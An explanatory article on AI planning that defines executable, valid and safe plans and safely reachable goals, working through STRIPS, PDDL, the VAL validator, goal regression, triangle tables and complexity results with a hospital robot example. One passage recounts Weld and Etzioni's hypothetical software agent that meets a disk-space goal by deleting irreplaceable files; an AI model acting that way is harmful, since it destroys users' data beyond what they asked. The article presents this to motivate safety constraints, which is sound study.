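# Executable Plans and Safely Reachable Goals in AI Planning

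## Plans, preconditions, goals and safety limits

A plan is executable if the agent can perform each of the plan's actions in order. A goal is safely reachable if the agent has some way to reach it without ever breaking the safety limits its designers set.

Both ideas belong to AI planning, the part of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. A planner is a program that takes a description of the world, a starting situation and a goal, and searches for actions that lead from the start to the goal. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) traces the field to about 1966 and the wish to give a wheeled robot some autonomy.

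Most planners use a state model, in which a state is a complete description of the modelled world at one moment. The model has a finite set S of states, a start state s₀, a set S_G of goal states, a finite set A of actions, and a transition function δ, where δ(s, a) is the state that results from performing action a in state s. Each action has preconditions, which must hold in a state for the agent to perform the action there, and effects, which are the changes the action makes.

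The function δ is partial, meaning that it has no value for some pairs of state and action. An action is applicable in a state if δ has a value for that pair. In an example from Aiello and Georgievski, a person locked inside a house without the keys cannot open the door, so the model has no transition for opening it from that state. In some presentations of planning, an action with a false precondition can still be executed but changes nothing, so every sequence of actions is executable.

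Classical planning, the simplest form, adds the strong assumptions that the planner has a complete description of the start state, that each action has exactly one outcome in a given state, and that only the agent's actions change the world.

### STRIPS and PDDL

Listing every state and transition by hand is impractical for all but very small problems, so planners use languages that describe actions compactly. Most of these languages descend from STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, a program built for robot research and later used on the robot Shakey. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes each operator (an action in the model) by a name with parameters, a precondition formula, a list of facts the operator makes true, and a list of facts it may make false. An operator for pushing an object from x to y might require that the robot and the object both be at x.

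Anything on neither list stays as it was. Cordell Green's earlier system needed explicit axioms for everything an action left unchanged, such as the fact that boxes stay put when the robot drives off. Nilsson and Fikes replaced those axioms with this convention.

In the simplified version now in general use, a problem is a tuple ⟨F, O, I, G⟩ of atoms (elementary facts), operators, initial state and goal. A state is the set of atoms true in it. An action a is applicable in s when pre(a) ⊆ s, and the new state is

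s′ = (s ∪ add(a)) \ del(a).

This follows Aiello and Georgievski, who apply an action's additions before its deletions. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) follows a standard textbook and applies the deletions first. The two orders give different results only when an action adds and deletes the same atom.

Drew McDermott and colleagues wrote PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, in 1998 for the first International Planning Competition. It splits a task into a domain description, which defines the kinds of facts and actions that many problems share, and a problem description, which gives the objects, start state and goal of one problem. A 2002 version added numbers, which are useful for quantities such as fuel or battery charge.

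Nilsson and Fikes also warned against confusing operators with routines. A planner applies an operator to a description of the world, whereas a routine is the code that makes the robot roll forward. When a planner treats a plan as executable, it therefore means that the plan is executable in a model, which may leave out problems such as a flat tyre.

### Executable, valid and safe plans

Percassi, Castellanos-Paez and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Quantify Plans Robustness in Real-world Applications*, write EXEC(Π) for the set of executable plans of a planning task Π, and PLANS(Π) for the set of valid ones. Neither set involves safety. To bring it in, let L be the set of states that satisfy the safety limits, and let SAFE(Π, L) be the set of safe plans. For a sequence of actions π = ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ starting in s₀, with sᵢ = δ(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ):

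- π is in EXEC(Π) if each aᵢ is applicable in sᵢ₋₁;
- π is in PLANS(Π) if it is in EXEC(Π) and sₙ satisfies the goal;
- π is in SAFE(Π, L) if it is in PLANS(Π) and all of s₀, s₁, …, sₙ are in L.

So SAFE(Π, L) ⊆ PLANS(Π) ⊆ EXEC(Π). The sequence of states s₀, …, sₙ is the plan's trace, and in a deterministic model an executable plan has exactly one. The goal is a condition on the last state of the trace, while the limits apply to the whole trace. Some limits, such as a rule against using a lift more than once, can't be checked one state at a time, so L has to be a set of permitted traces instead of permitted states.

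All this depends on the start state as well as the model. Percassi and colleagues show that when the start state changes, the same plan may stay valid, remain executable but miss the goal, or fail partway.

Terminology varies between papers. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) sorts plans into infeasible, feasible but unsafe, and feasible and safe. A "feasible" plan there must reach the goal, so the term corresponds to "valid" here. In one example, a robot is told to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Moving to the table and leaving the knife on it achieves the goal but endangers the child, while a safe plan is to put the knife in a drawer and close it.

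Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, use "valid" more strictly. Their extension of PDDL lets a modeller state conditions on a plan's whole trace, and a plan that breaks a mandatory condition is invalid even if it ends at the goal. They allow such constraints in the domain description because some are safety or operating conditions "that are not physical limitations". This phrase helps distinguish safety limits from preconditions, since preconditions normally record what the agent can do and safety limits rule out some of it.

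### A delivery robot with a limited battery

A hospital robot has to get from its dock to the ward. The dock opens onto a hall, and two routes lead from the hall to the ward. One goes through a wet corridor, and the other goes by lift to a landing and then to the ward. The robot's only action is to move to a neighbouring place, so it cannot recharge. Each move needs at least 1 unit of battery and uses 1 unit. The two safety limits are that the robot must never enter the wet corridor and that its battery must never fall below 1 unit.

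A state here is a place and a battery level, such as (hall, 3). In plain STRIPS, the move from dock to hall with 4 units in the battery has the preconditions at-dock and battery-4, deletes both, and adds at-hall and battery-3. Every battery level needs its own copy of the action, but numeric variables in PDDL make these copies unnecessary.

| Battery at start | Moves, from the dock | Trace | Executable | Reaches the ward | Keeps the limits |
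|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | ward | none | no | – | – |
| 4 | hall, lift | (dock, 4), (hall, 3), (lift, 2) | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | hall, corridor, ward | (dock, 4), (hall, 3), (corridor, 2), (ward, 1) | yes | yes | no, enters the corridor |
| 4 | hall, lift, landing, ward | (dock, 4), (hall, 3), (lift, 2), (landing, 1), (ward, 0) | yes | yes | no, ends at 0 |
| 5 | hall, lift, landing, ward | (dock, 5), (hall, 4), (lift, 3), (landing, 2), (ward, 1) | yes | yes | yes |

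Only the plan in the bottom row is safe. Driving straight from the dock to the ward has no trace because the two places are not neighbours, so there is nothing to test against the limits. The model does not cover what a real robot would do if given that command.

The lift route with 4 units is the case most likely to confuse readers, because the precondition and the safety limit both use the number 1. A move requires 1 unit beforehand, while the limit requires 1 unit in every state, including the last. The plan is executable and valid but unsafe, because the robot has exactly 1 unit on the landing, which is enough for the final move but leaves it with none.

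### This plan, or any plan

"Executable plan" and "safely reachable goal" differ in two ways that are easy to confuse. A plan is executable if its actions can be performed, whereas a goal is safely reachable if it can be reached within the safety limits. The first term also describes a given plan, while the second requires only that some suitable plan exist.

Suppose the robot is at the dock with 4 units of battery and is given the lift plan. It can execute this plan, but the plan is unsafe because it breaks a safety limit on arrival. The only other valid plan, through the corridor, breaks a limit on the way, and any detour would use more battery. The ward is therefore reachable from this state but not safely reachable.

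With 5 units, the ward becomes safely reachable, but the corridor plan is still unsafe and driving straight from dock to ward is still not executable. We therefore can't tell whether a particular plan is safe just from knowing that a safe plan exists. If a plan is safe, however, it is also executable by definition.

The standard existence question in classical planning leaves safety out. Aiello and Georgievski define the plan existence problem as finding whether any plan solves a given task, and for the robot with 4 units the answer is yes. (Asking merely whether some *executable* plan exists would be pointless, since the empty plan always is one.)

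A designer may also want to know whether *every* plan for a goal respects a limit, because then it does not matter which one the planner returns. *Goal-constrained Planning Domain Model Verification of Safety Properties* (2018) checks this by searching for a counterexample, a plan that reaches the goal and violates the safety property. The counterexample must be non-redundant, meaning that no part of it would reach the goal without the rest. With 5 units, the corridor plan to the ward is a counterexample. If the goal were the lift, a plan that went into the corridor, came back to the hall and then took the lift would not count, because the visit to the corridor is not needed to reach the lift.

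Some work defines safety without reference to a goal. In *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026), a state is unsafe if no policy (a rule for choosing the next action) can guarantee avoiding certain fail states from it. Suppose the robot also had a "wait" action that used no battery. At the dock with 4 units, it would then be in a safe state because it could wait there forever, but this would not make the ward any more safely reachable. Whether avoiding fail states is enough depends on the robot's purpose. A hospital that needs deliveries will also require the robot to be able to reach its goal safely.

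### Three meanings of "safe"

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) was an early call for planners that avoid harm. Its title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. In one of its examples, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up.

They proposed two kinds of constraint. A *dont-disturb* constraint holds throughout the plan and overrides the goal, so an agent that can free disk space only by deleting valuable files should refuse the request. A *restore* constraint, such as closing drawers after use, applies only at the end, and the goal overrides it. A sequence of actions that is executable from the initial world W₀ satisfies dont-disturb(C) if every instance of C that is true in W₀ is still true after each action. Like the definition of a safe plan above,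 this definition first requires the actions to be executable.

The two definitions differ when the start state is already bad. If the robot began in the wet corridor, a flat ban on being there would make every plan unsafe, including the plan to drive out. Under dont-disturb, the robot may drive out because the constraint protects only what was true at the start. Taken literally, the definition also lets it drive back in. Weld and Etzioni accepted this looseness because it makes any set of dont-disturb constraints mutually consistent, whereas checking the consistency of ordinary behavioural constraints is undecidable.

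Their planner checks each new action against the constraints before adding it. If the action threatens a constraint, the planner can try to disarm the threat, here by adding a step that copies the file to tape before the deletion. Otherwise it drops the action and looks for another.

For Weld and Etzioni, a safe agent does no harm of the specified kinds. Zhang and colleagues use the word in nearly the same way: they call a plan safe if it triggers no danger.

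In other work, such as *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021), a safe plan is "a plan that will not fail". Earlier, *Planning with Incomplete Information* (Kakas, Miller and Toni, 2000) called a plan weak if it works under some way of filling in the missing facts, and safe if it is sure to be executable and to reach the goal whatever those facts are. In one example, the goal is to protect a patient whose blood type is unknown. Injection A works for type O and injection B for everyone else, so a safe plan is to give both. The definition does not cover what the unneeded injection might do to the patient.

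Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea selectively in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*. Their robot may try a reversible action on an unverified assumption, because a mistake only wastes time, but it must never perform an irreversible action whose preconditions are false. Following this rule comes close to avoiding harm, partly because the preconditions include safety requirements. For example, pulling a module out of a live power unit ruins the connector, so flight rules require approval from Earth, and that approval is a precondition of the action.

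The word "safe" has yet another meaning in research on learning action models, which describe the preconditions and effects that a planner assumes actions have. An action model is called safe if it permits an action only where the action is really applicable and predicts its result correctly. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) justifies the name partly by arguing that a planner with such a model can enforce more conventional kinds of safety and expect them to carry over to the real world. The planner still has to enforce them, because even a perfectly accurate model of the hospital would permit the move into the wet corridor, since the robot can drive there.

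## How a given plan is checked

### Running the plan forwards

The most direct way to check a plan is to run it through the model. A checker holds one state s at a time, starting with s₀, and works as follows:

1. Test whether s₀ satisfies the safety limits.
2. Take the next action a and test whether pre(a) ⊆ s. If a precondition is false, stop, because the plan is not executable.
3. Otherwise apply the effects of a to get the new state, and test the limits there.
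4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no actions remain, then test the goal in the last state.

A false precondition must end the run because it leaves the later actions with no state to start from. After a broken limit, the model still has a next state, so the checker can record the breach and continue checking whether the plan is at least executable and valid. If the robot sets off along the lift route with 3 units of battery, its trace is (dock, 3), (hall, 2), (lift, 1), (landing, 0). The checker records a broken limit on the landing, where the battery is below 1, and then stops because the last move needs 1 unit.

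Checking a limit on the whole trace takes a little more memory. For a rule against using the lift more than once, for example, the checker would also count lift rides.

The work for each action depends on the length of its precondition and effect lists and on the limits, so a plan with twice as many actions takes about twice as long to check. The size of the state space doesn't matter. A model with 50 atoms can have 2⁵⁰ states, or about 10¹⁵, but a plan of 20 actions passes through at most 21 of them. Checking a plan therefore takes much less computation than finding out whether any safe plan exists, which can mean searching a large part of the state space. The short checking time also depends on each action having one outcome. If every action had two, a 20-step plan could have about a million traces.

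### VAL and what it reports

Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe VAL, the best-known validator for PDDL. They first built it for the 2002 planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans from the competitors. They use the definitions of "executable" and "valid" given earlier, extended to actions that take time.

In its simplest mode, VAL reports only that a plan has failed. A verbose mode lists the actions that failed, but Howey and colleagues found this of limited use, since a complicated precondition may fail because of one small fact. In their example, a factory machine can't start processing because nobody has switched it on. They therefore added advice to VAL's output. For each unmet condition, VAL lists the facts that would have to become true or false and the numerical comparisons that would have to hold, along with the current values. For the lift route with 3 units,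 the advice would be that the last move needs a battery of at least 1 and the battery is at 0.

The advice does not include actions that would bring this about. Choosing them can be as hard as planning from scratch, although Howey and colleagues automate the repair when only one action could make it. VAL can also produce a typeset report with a step-by-step account of the run, a timeline of the actions and graphs of the numerical quantities.

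Actions that take time make checking harder, because a condition may have to hold throughout an action, not only before and after it. Howey and colleagues give the example t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0 for all times t between 0 and 3. The expression equals 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but −1 at t = 1. VAL has to find the points where such a curve crosses zero. Howey and colleagues needed this for Beagle 2, a Mars lander whose battery charged from solar power while its activities drained it. The charge could dip below the permitted minimum in the middle of a plan and recover later.

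In VAL, a plan that breaks a condition of this kind is not executable, because the definition of an executable plan includes the conditions that must hold during actions. The hospital robot's lift plan with 4 units, by contrast, was executable but unsafe. Both systems have a battery minimum, and the verdicts differ only because the minimum was written in a different part of each model. Someone who reads "not executable" in a validator's output therefore can't tell from that alone whether the machine would have been unable to act or only forbidden to.

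A shared validator also settles disputes about what PDDL means. Howey and colleagues note that a proof of a planner's correctness is only as good as its authors' reading of the language, and that testing plans with one tool exposes differences in those readings. But everyone then depends on that tool, and Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) warned that VAL's C++ code is heavily optimised for speed, which can obscure how it relates to the official meaning of PDDL and may make the two diverge.

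### Working backwards from the goal

Running a plan forwards checks it from only one start state. To find out how much charge the robot needs for the lift route, the hospital would have to repeat the run for each battery level. Regression covers all battery levels at once by starting at the end of the plan and working out what must be true before each action.

Fritz and McIlraith (2007), in *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution*, define the regression of a condition φ through an action a as the condition that holds before a if and only if φ holds after it. Write this as R_a(φ). In STRIPS it takes very little computation. Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)*, treat the goal as a set of atoms g. If a deletes any atom in g, then a cannot be the last step before g. Otherwise, the condition before a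 is

(g \ add(a)) ∪ pre(a).

Atoms that a supplies drop out, and the preconditions of a come in. In their example, a robot in the kitchen has to fetch a cake from the backyard. The plan is to move to the backyard, pick up the cake, move back and put it down. Working backwards from "cake in kitchen", the successive conditions are:

- before putting it down, the robot is in the kitchen and holds the cake;
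- before moving back, it is in the backyard and holds the cake;
- before picking it up, it is in the backyard with a free hand, and the cake is there;
- before setting out, it is in the kitchen with a free hand, and the cake is in the backyard.

There is also a dog in the kitchen, but its position isn't part of any condition because the plan works wherever the dog is. A forward run would include the dog's position in every state.

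A set of atoms can only require facts to be true. Expressing a limit such as "not in the wet corridor" takes either an extra atom for being outside the corridor or the more general version of regression, which works on logical formulas.

The formula above merges an action's preconditions with everything else the plan needs. Separating them lets us write the conditions for executable, valid and safe plans side by side. Here G is the goal, S is the safety limit, ⟨⟩ is the empty plan, and (a, π) is the action a followed by the rest of the plan π.

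| | Empty plan | Longer plan |
|---|---|---|
| Executable | Exec(⟨⟩) = true | Exec(a, π) = pre(a) ∧ R_a(Exec(π)) |
| Valid | Valid(⟨⟩) = G | Valid(a, π) = pre(a) ∧ R_a(Valid(π)) |
| Safe | Safe(⟨⟩) = G ∧ S | Safe(a, π) = S ∧ pre(a) ∧ R_a(Safe(π)) |

Exec and Valid differ only in the condition they start from. Safe starts from a stronger condition than Valid and adds S again at every step, so the limit applies to every state the robot passes through.

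For the hospital robot, let b be the battery level. A move uses 1 unit, so "b ≥ k after the move" becomes "b ≥ k + 1 before it". Regression also replaces "at the ward" with "true" if the move leads to the ward, and with "false" if it leads anywhere else. Read from the top, this table works backwards along the lift route:

| Robot is at | Remaining moves | Executable if | Valid if | Safe if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
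| ward | none | any b | any b | b ≥ 1 |
| landing | ward | b ≥ 1 | b ≥ 1 | b ≥ 2 |
| lift | landing, ward | b ≥ 2 | b ≥ 2 | b ≥ 3 |
| hall | lift, landing, ward | b ≥ 3 | b ≥ 3 | b ≥ 4 |
| dock | hall, lift, landing, ward | b ≥ 4 | b ≥ 4 | b ≥ 5 |

The lift route is therefore executable and valid from 4 units but safe only from 5. Regression carries the extra unit back from the top row to the dock.

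The corridor route has three moves, so it is executable and valid with at least 3 units of battery. The condition for Safe is false just before the last move, because the move's precondition requires the robot to be in the corridor and S requires it not to be. The condition stays false when worked back to the dock, so the route is not safe at any battery level.

The short plan "hall, lift" is executable from 2 units. Its last move leads to the lift, so regression immediately turns "at the ward" into "false", and the plan is not valid from any battery level. A forward run from 5 units would also have shown that the plan misses the ward, but not whether it would succeed from another battery level.

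Fritz and McIlraith prove that a plan is valid in a situation exactly when the regressed condition holds there, so regression and running the plan forwards always give the same answer, though they can take different amounts of computation. In plain STRIPS, the condition grows by at most one action's preconditions per step. When the effects of actions depend on circumstances, each step may replace a short condition with a longer one, and in the worst case the condition grows exponentially with the length of the plan. For a single known start state, running the plan forwards is usually better.

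### "Holds after" and "can be executed"

Logicians write the same check in the situation calculus, a language for describing worlds that change through named actions. It has a predicate Poss(a), which is true when the agent can perform a. In a modern version of the language, [δ]φ means that φ holds after the sequence of actions δ. Belle (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans*, defines

Exec(⟨⟩) = true,  Exec(a·δ) = Poss(a) ∧ [a]Exec(δ),

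and tests a plan δ for a goal φ by asking whether the description of the domain entails

Exec(δ) ∧ [δ]φ.

This is the same recursion as before, with [a] in place of R_a. The formula [a]φ describes the state after a, and regression translates it into a condition on the state before a.

Proving [δ]φ is not enough by itself, because [δ]φ can be true even when nobody can carry out the plan δ. *Actions* (Brachman and Levesque 2005) gives the example of a robot that can pick up an object only if it is holding nothing. The robot's plan is to pick up A, pick up B, drop B, repair B and then drop A. The axioms imply that B is unbroken afterwards, because repairing an object leaves it unbroken and dropping A does nothing to B. But the robot can't perform the sequence, since it is still holding A when it should pick up B. Brachman and Levesque therefore separate the projection task, which is to work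 out what would be true after a sequence, from the legality task, which is to work out whether the agent could perform it.

How little [δ]φ tells us about an impossible plan depends on the logic. In dynamic logic, a related formalism for reasoning about programs, [π]A is true if A holds in every state that program π can reach (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Propositional Dynamic Logic*). If π has no run from the current state, it reaches no states, so [π]A is vacuously true whatever A is. For example, let δ be the single move from the dock straight to the ward, which the model doesn't allow. In dynamic logic, "after δ the robot is at the ward" and "after δ the robot is in the wet corridor" are then both true. Dynamic logic also has the formula ⟨π⟩A, which requires a run of π that ends with A true. For deterministic actions, ⟨δ⟩φ amounts to Exec(δ) ∧ [δ]φ.

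Belle's logic assigns a resulting situation to every sequence of actions, even those the agent can't perform. The effects of δ would put the robot at the ward, so "after δ the robot is at the ward" is true and "after δ the robot is in the corridor" is false. These results are more sensible, but they describe what would follow if the robot could make the move. Neither logic rules the plan out without Exec(δ).

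A safety limit adds one more condition for each state along the way. If δᵢ is the first i actions of δ, a plan with n actions is safe when

Exec(δ) ∧ [δ]φ ∧ [δ₀]S ∧ [δ₁]S ∧ … ∧ [δₙ]S.

Without Exec(δ), this formula would be vacuously true in dynamic logic for any plan whose first action is impossible, provided the start state is within the limits, so the check would accept that plan as safe.

Belle also distinguishes between a plan that is executable and one that the agent knows to be executable. In one of his examples, a robot can quench an object (cool it rapidly, which makes it fragile) only if the object is metal. The object is metal, so the robot could carry out the plan to pick it up, quench it and drop it. But the robot doesn't know what the object is made of, so it can't know in advance that the plan is executable.

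### Triangle tables

Planners stored the results of backward checking before anyone had formally defined goal regression. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) introduced the triangle table, which records the facts each step of a plan needs and where those facts come from, so that the robot could tell partway through a plan whether the rest would still work.

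In their example, the robot is in room R1, a box is in room R2, and door D1 joins the two rooms. The goal is to have a box in R1. The plan has two steps: go through the door, then push the box back through it.

| | From the start state | From step 1 | From step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: go from R1 to R2 | robot in R1; D1 joins R1 to R2 | | |
| Step 2: push the box from R2 to R1 | box in R2; D1 joins R1 to R2; doors work both ways | robot in R2 | |
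| Goal: a box in R1 | the box is a box | | box in R1; robot in R1 |

Each row lists the facts available for its step. The column under a step begins with the facts that step adds, and a fact disappears from the column once a later step deletes it. "Robot in R2" is missing from the bottom row because the robot leaves R2 when it pushes the box. Fikes and colleagues mark the facts that a step or the goal uses, which here are all of them except "robot in R1" in the bottom right corner.

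The facts the plan needs from step i onwards are the marked ones in row i and the rows below it, counting only the columns for facts that exist before step i. Fikes and colleagues call this rectangle the ith kernel. The kernel for step 2 contains the facts that the box and the robot are in R2, that the door joins the rooms and works both ways, and that the box is a box. If all the marked facts in this kernel are true, the robot can push the box and reach the goal, no matter how the robot came to be in R2. The kernel for step 1 is the whole "start state" column and gives a precondition for the entire plan. During execution, the program PLANEX used the kernels to decide which step to perform next.

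Fikes and colleagues claim only that a true kernel is sufficient for the rest of the plan to work. It may not be necessary, because the table records the facts STRIPS used to prove each precondition, and other facts might also prove it. Fritz and McIlraith later attached to each step the regression of the goal and all remaining preconditions, which gives a necessary and sufficient condition.

The tables also let the robot reuse a plan with other objects, but this introduced a new kind of error. For example, a plan might push box 1 to one place and box 2 to another. When these boxes and places are replaced with variables, both box variables can stand for the same box. The generalised table then implies that this box is in two places at once, because the original plan never had to delete the first box's position when it moved the second. Fikes and colleagues fixed this by keeping the first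 position in the table only if the two boxes are different.

Chen's blog post *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, named after the 1972 paper, recasts triangle tables as goal regression because the original construction is hard to grasp at first. Chen and colleagues still use this idea in their planner, MOOSE, which regresses goals through the solutions of small training problems and turns the resulting conditions into general rules for choosing actions. MOOSE outperformed leading planners by large margins on domains where it is easy to find a plan but hard to find the shortest one.

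Triangle tables track only preconditions and the goal, not safety limits. For the lift route, the kernels would correspond to the "valid" column of the battery table above. A robot in the hall with 3 units would find the relevant kernel true, carry on, and arrive at the ward with an empty battery. If the triangle table stored the "safe" column instead, the robot would stop in the hall, because the rest of the route is safe only with at least 4 units.

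## How safe reachability of a goal is computed

Regression showed that one route, the lift route, is safe from the dock with at least 5 units of battery. To decide whether the ward is safely reachable from a given state, a planner has to consider every route, which it can do by working backwards from the goal through all actions at once.

### The backward algorithm

For a set of states Y, let Back(Y) be the set of states with at least one applicable action leading into Y. As before, S_G is the set of goal states and L the set of states that satisfy the safety limits. The algorithm builds up a set W:

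1. Start with W₀ = S_G ∩ L, the goal states within the limits.
2. Add every state within the limits that has an applicable action leading into the set, so that Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ ∪ (L ∩ Back(Wᵢ)).
3. Stop when a round adds nothing, and call the result W.

W is a fixpoint, meaning another round would leave it unchanged. The algorithm must stop because every round except the last adds at least one state, and the model has finitely many states.

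The goal is safely reachable from exactly the states in W. To prove this, it is enough to show that Wᵢ contains exactly the states that have a safe plan of at most i actions.

Every state in Wᵢ has such a plan. The states in W₀ have the empty plan. A state added in round i + 1 is within the limits and has an action leading into Wᵢ. That action, followed by the safe plan from the next state, is a safe plan of at most i + 1 actions.

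Conversely, suppose a state s₀ has a safe plan of n actions with the trace s₀, …, sₙ. The last state, sₙ, is a goal state within the limits, so it is in W₀. The state before it, sₙ₋₁, is within the limits and has an action leading to sₙ, so it is in W₁. Repeating this step back along the trace shows that s₀ is in Wₙ, which completes the proof.

The proof also gives a policy in which the robot always chooses an action that leads to a state from an earlier round. Such an action exists because the round in which a state first appears is the length of its shortest safe plan. Just staying inside W would not be enough, because a robot with a "wait" action could stay there forever without delivering anything.

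The same computation is standard in model checking, a field that verifies hardware and software by finding which states of a system satisfy a logical formula. Jackson (2023), in *CTL Model Checking*, writes E[φ U ψ] for "there is a path on which φ holds until ψ does" and computes it with the same kind of backward iteration. For safe arrival, φ is the safety limits and ψ is the goal together with those limits. ψ must include the limits because "φ until ψ" does not require φ to hold in the final state.

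Some definitions in robotics have the same gap. In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a state is in the reach-avoid set if a controller can drive the system from that state to the target while avoiding failure "at all prior times". The lift plan from the dock with 4 units breaks the battery limit only on arrival, so it would pass this test unless the designer removed "ward with 0 units" from the target.

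### The robot's winning set

Suppose the hospital robot's battery holds at most 5 units. With six places and battery levels from 0 to 5, the model has 36 states, of which 25 are within the limits. The algorithm runs as follows:

| Round | States added | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Start | ward with 1 to 5 units | 5 |
| 1 | landing with 2 to 5 | 4 |
| 2 | lift with 3 to 5 | 3 |
| 3 | hall with 4 or 5 | 2 |
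| 4 | dock with 5 | 1 |
| 5 | none | 0 |

These 15 states are the robot's winning set. The set excludes the wet corridor, although the corridor is next to the ward, because the algorithm adds only states within the limits. The battery thresholds match those from regressing the lift plan, since no other route can be safe. In a building with several permitted routes, the algorithm would find the lowest threshold for each place across those routes.

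The other 10 states within the limits are trap states: the landing with 1 unit, the lift with 1 or 2, the hall with 1 to 3, and the dock with 1 to 4. A trap state can look harmless because the robot may still have applicable moves that keep it within the limits. For example, a safe delivery is already impossible from the dock with 4 units, but the robot can still move to the hall, the lift and then the landing without leaving the limits. It then has 1 unit left, and any further move would take the battery to 0.

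A controller that checks only whether the next state is within the limits would therefore permit three moves and then get stuck. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) makes the related point that a rule to avoid failure at each step may become impossible to follow, because failure is already unavoidable from some states that have not yet failed. Trap states here also include milder cases, such as the dock with 4 units when the robot can wait there without using its battery.

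### Reaching, staying safe and arriving safely

Three sets of states are easy to mix up here: those from which the robot can reach the ward at all, those from which it can stay within the limits forever, and those from which it can reach the ward safely. This table gives the battery needed for each, assuming the robot has a "wait" action that uses no battery:

| Place | Can reach the ward | Can stay safe forever | Can reach the ward safely |
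|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | any level | at least 1 | at least 1 |
| Landing | at least 1 | at least 1 | at least 2 |
| Lift | at least 2 | at least 1 | at least 3 |
| Hall | at least 2 | at least 1 | at least 4 |
| Dock | at least 3 | at least 1 | at least 5 |
| Wet corridor | at least 1 | never | never |

A robot at the dock with 4 units can reach the ward and can stay safe forever, but it can't do both with the same sequence of actions. So it isn't enough to compute the first two sets separately and take the states they share.

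In control theory, the viability kernel is the set of states from which a system can stay safe forever. It can differ from the set of states from which the system can reach a target. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) gives the example of a robot that is inside the viability kernel but has no path to its destination because obstacles block the way.

A robot may be able to reach its goal safely but not stay safe forever. Without the wait action, every move drains the battery, so the viability kernel is empty. The 15 winning states stay the same, because a safe plan only has to respect the limits until it ends. If the hospital also wants the robot to be able to stay safe after arriving, the algorithm should start from only the goal states in the viability kernel.

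To compute the viability kernel, an algorithm works in the other direction: it starts with all of L and repeatedly removes states that have no action leading to a remaining state. The choice of starting point matters. The winning set W satisfies the equation

Y = (S_G ∩ L) ∪ (L ∩ Back(Y)),

but once the robot can wait, so does the whole of L. The dock with 4 units, for example, has a wait action that leads back to the dock with 4 units, so a set containing this state supports its own membership. Farzan (2020), in *CTL Model Checking*, notes that the corresponding equation for "until" has many solutions and that the smallest is the right one. Growing the set from the goal gives the smallest. Shrinking it from L gives the largest, which here contains every state from which the robot can either arrive safely or stay safe forever.

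### Why the question is hard in general

With 36 states, the backward algorithm finishes almost immediately, but its running time grows with the number of states and transitions, and a STRIPS task with n atoms can have 2ⁿ states. Checking a given plan avoids this problem. It still takes polynomial time in richer planning languages, such as the one in *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning*, which can describe what an agent knows.

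Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a task has a plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the input size, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, and computer scientists generally expect that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it.

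To show that plan existence is in PSPACE, Bylander first bounds the length of the shortest plan. In a task with n atoms, a plan of 2ⁿ or more actions must visit some state twice, and cutting out the loop leaves a shorter plan. An algorithm can then check whether a plan of at most N actions leads from state S₁ to state S₂ by trying every state S₃ as a midpoint and checking the two halves one after the other, using the same memory for both. Each level of the recursion halves N, so a task with 50 atoms needs about 50 levels, with a few 50-bit states stored at each. That fits in a couple of kilobytes, whereas the backward algorithm might have to store a set of 10¹⁵ states. But the recursive algorithm can take a huge amount of time, because it may try 2⁵⁰ midpoints at every level.

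Bylander shows that planning is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE by turning the run of a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, into a planning task. The atoms record the symbol on each square of the tape, the machine's head position and its internal state. Three operators carry out each transition, and the goal is an atom that becomes true when the machine accepts its input. A plan exists if and only if the machine accepts. No operator needs more than two preconditions and two effects, so the hardness result holds even when actions are limited to that size.

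Bylander uses the convention that an action with a false precondition changes nothing, so a plan only has to reach the goal. Deleting the steps that do nothing turns any solution into an executable plan in the usual sense, so whether a plan exists does not depend on the convention. Preconditions still matter because they determine which effects the agent can bring about and when. Bylander shows that plan existence can be decided in polynomial time if no operator has preconditions.

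The time needed to check a plan depends on its length, and even the shortest plan may be exponentially long. This is why the problem can be so hard even though its solutions are easy to check. If operators can only make facts true and never false, the shortest plan has at most n actions, and plan existence is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly, and in this case the proof is the plan.

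### Adding safety limits

Safety limits on individual states do not change the complexity class. The midpoint algorithm still works if it skips every state outside the limits, and a formula for the limits is easy to evaluate in a given state. The limits also don't make the problem easier in the worst case, because ordinary planning is the special case in which every state is allowed.

Limits on the whole trace also leave the complexity class unchanged, at least for a large family of them. *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti, 2022) covers goals that refer to the history of a plan, such as "the agent has always paid the fare before getting on the bus". A safe plan ends in a state where the goal holds and the limits have held in every state so far, a condition this logic can express. Planning for such goals is PSPACE-complete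 when each action has one outcome, as it is for ordinary goals. When actions have several possible outcomes, planning is EXPTIME-complete for both kinds of goal. De Giacomo and colleagues keep track of the relevant parts of the history as the plan unfolds, much as a plan checker can count lift rides.

### When the agent must perform certain actions

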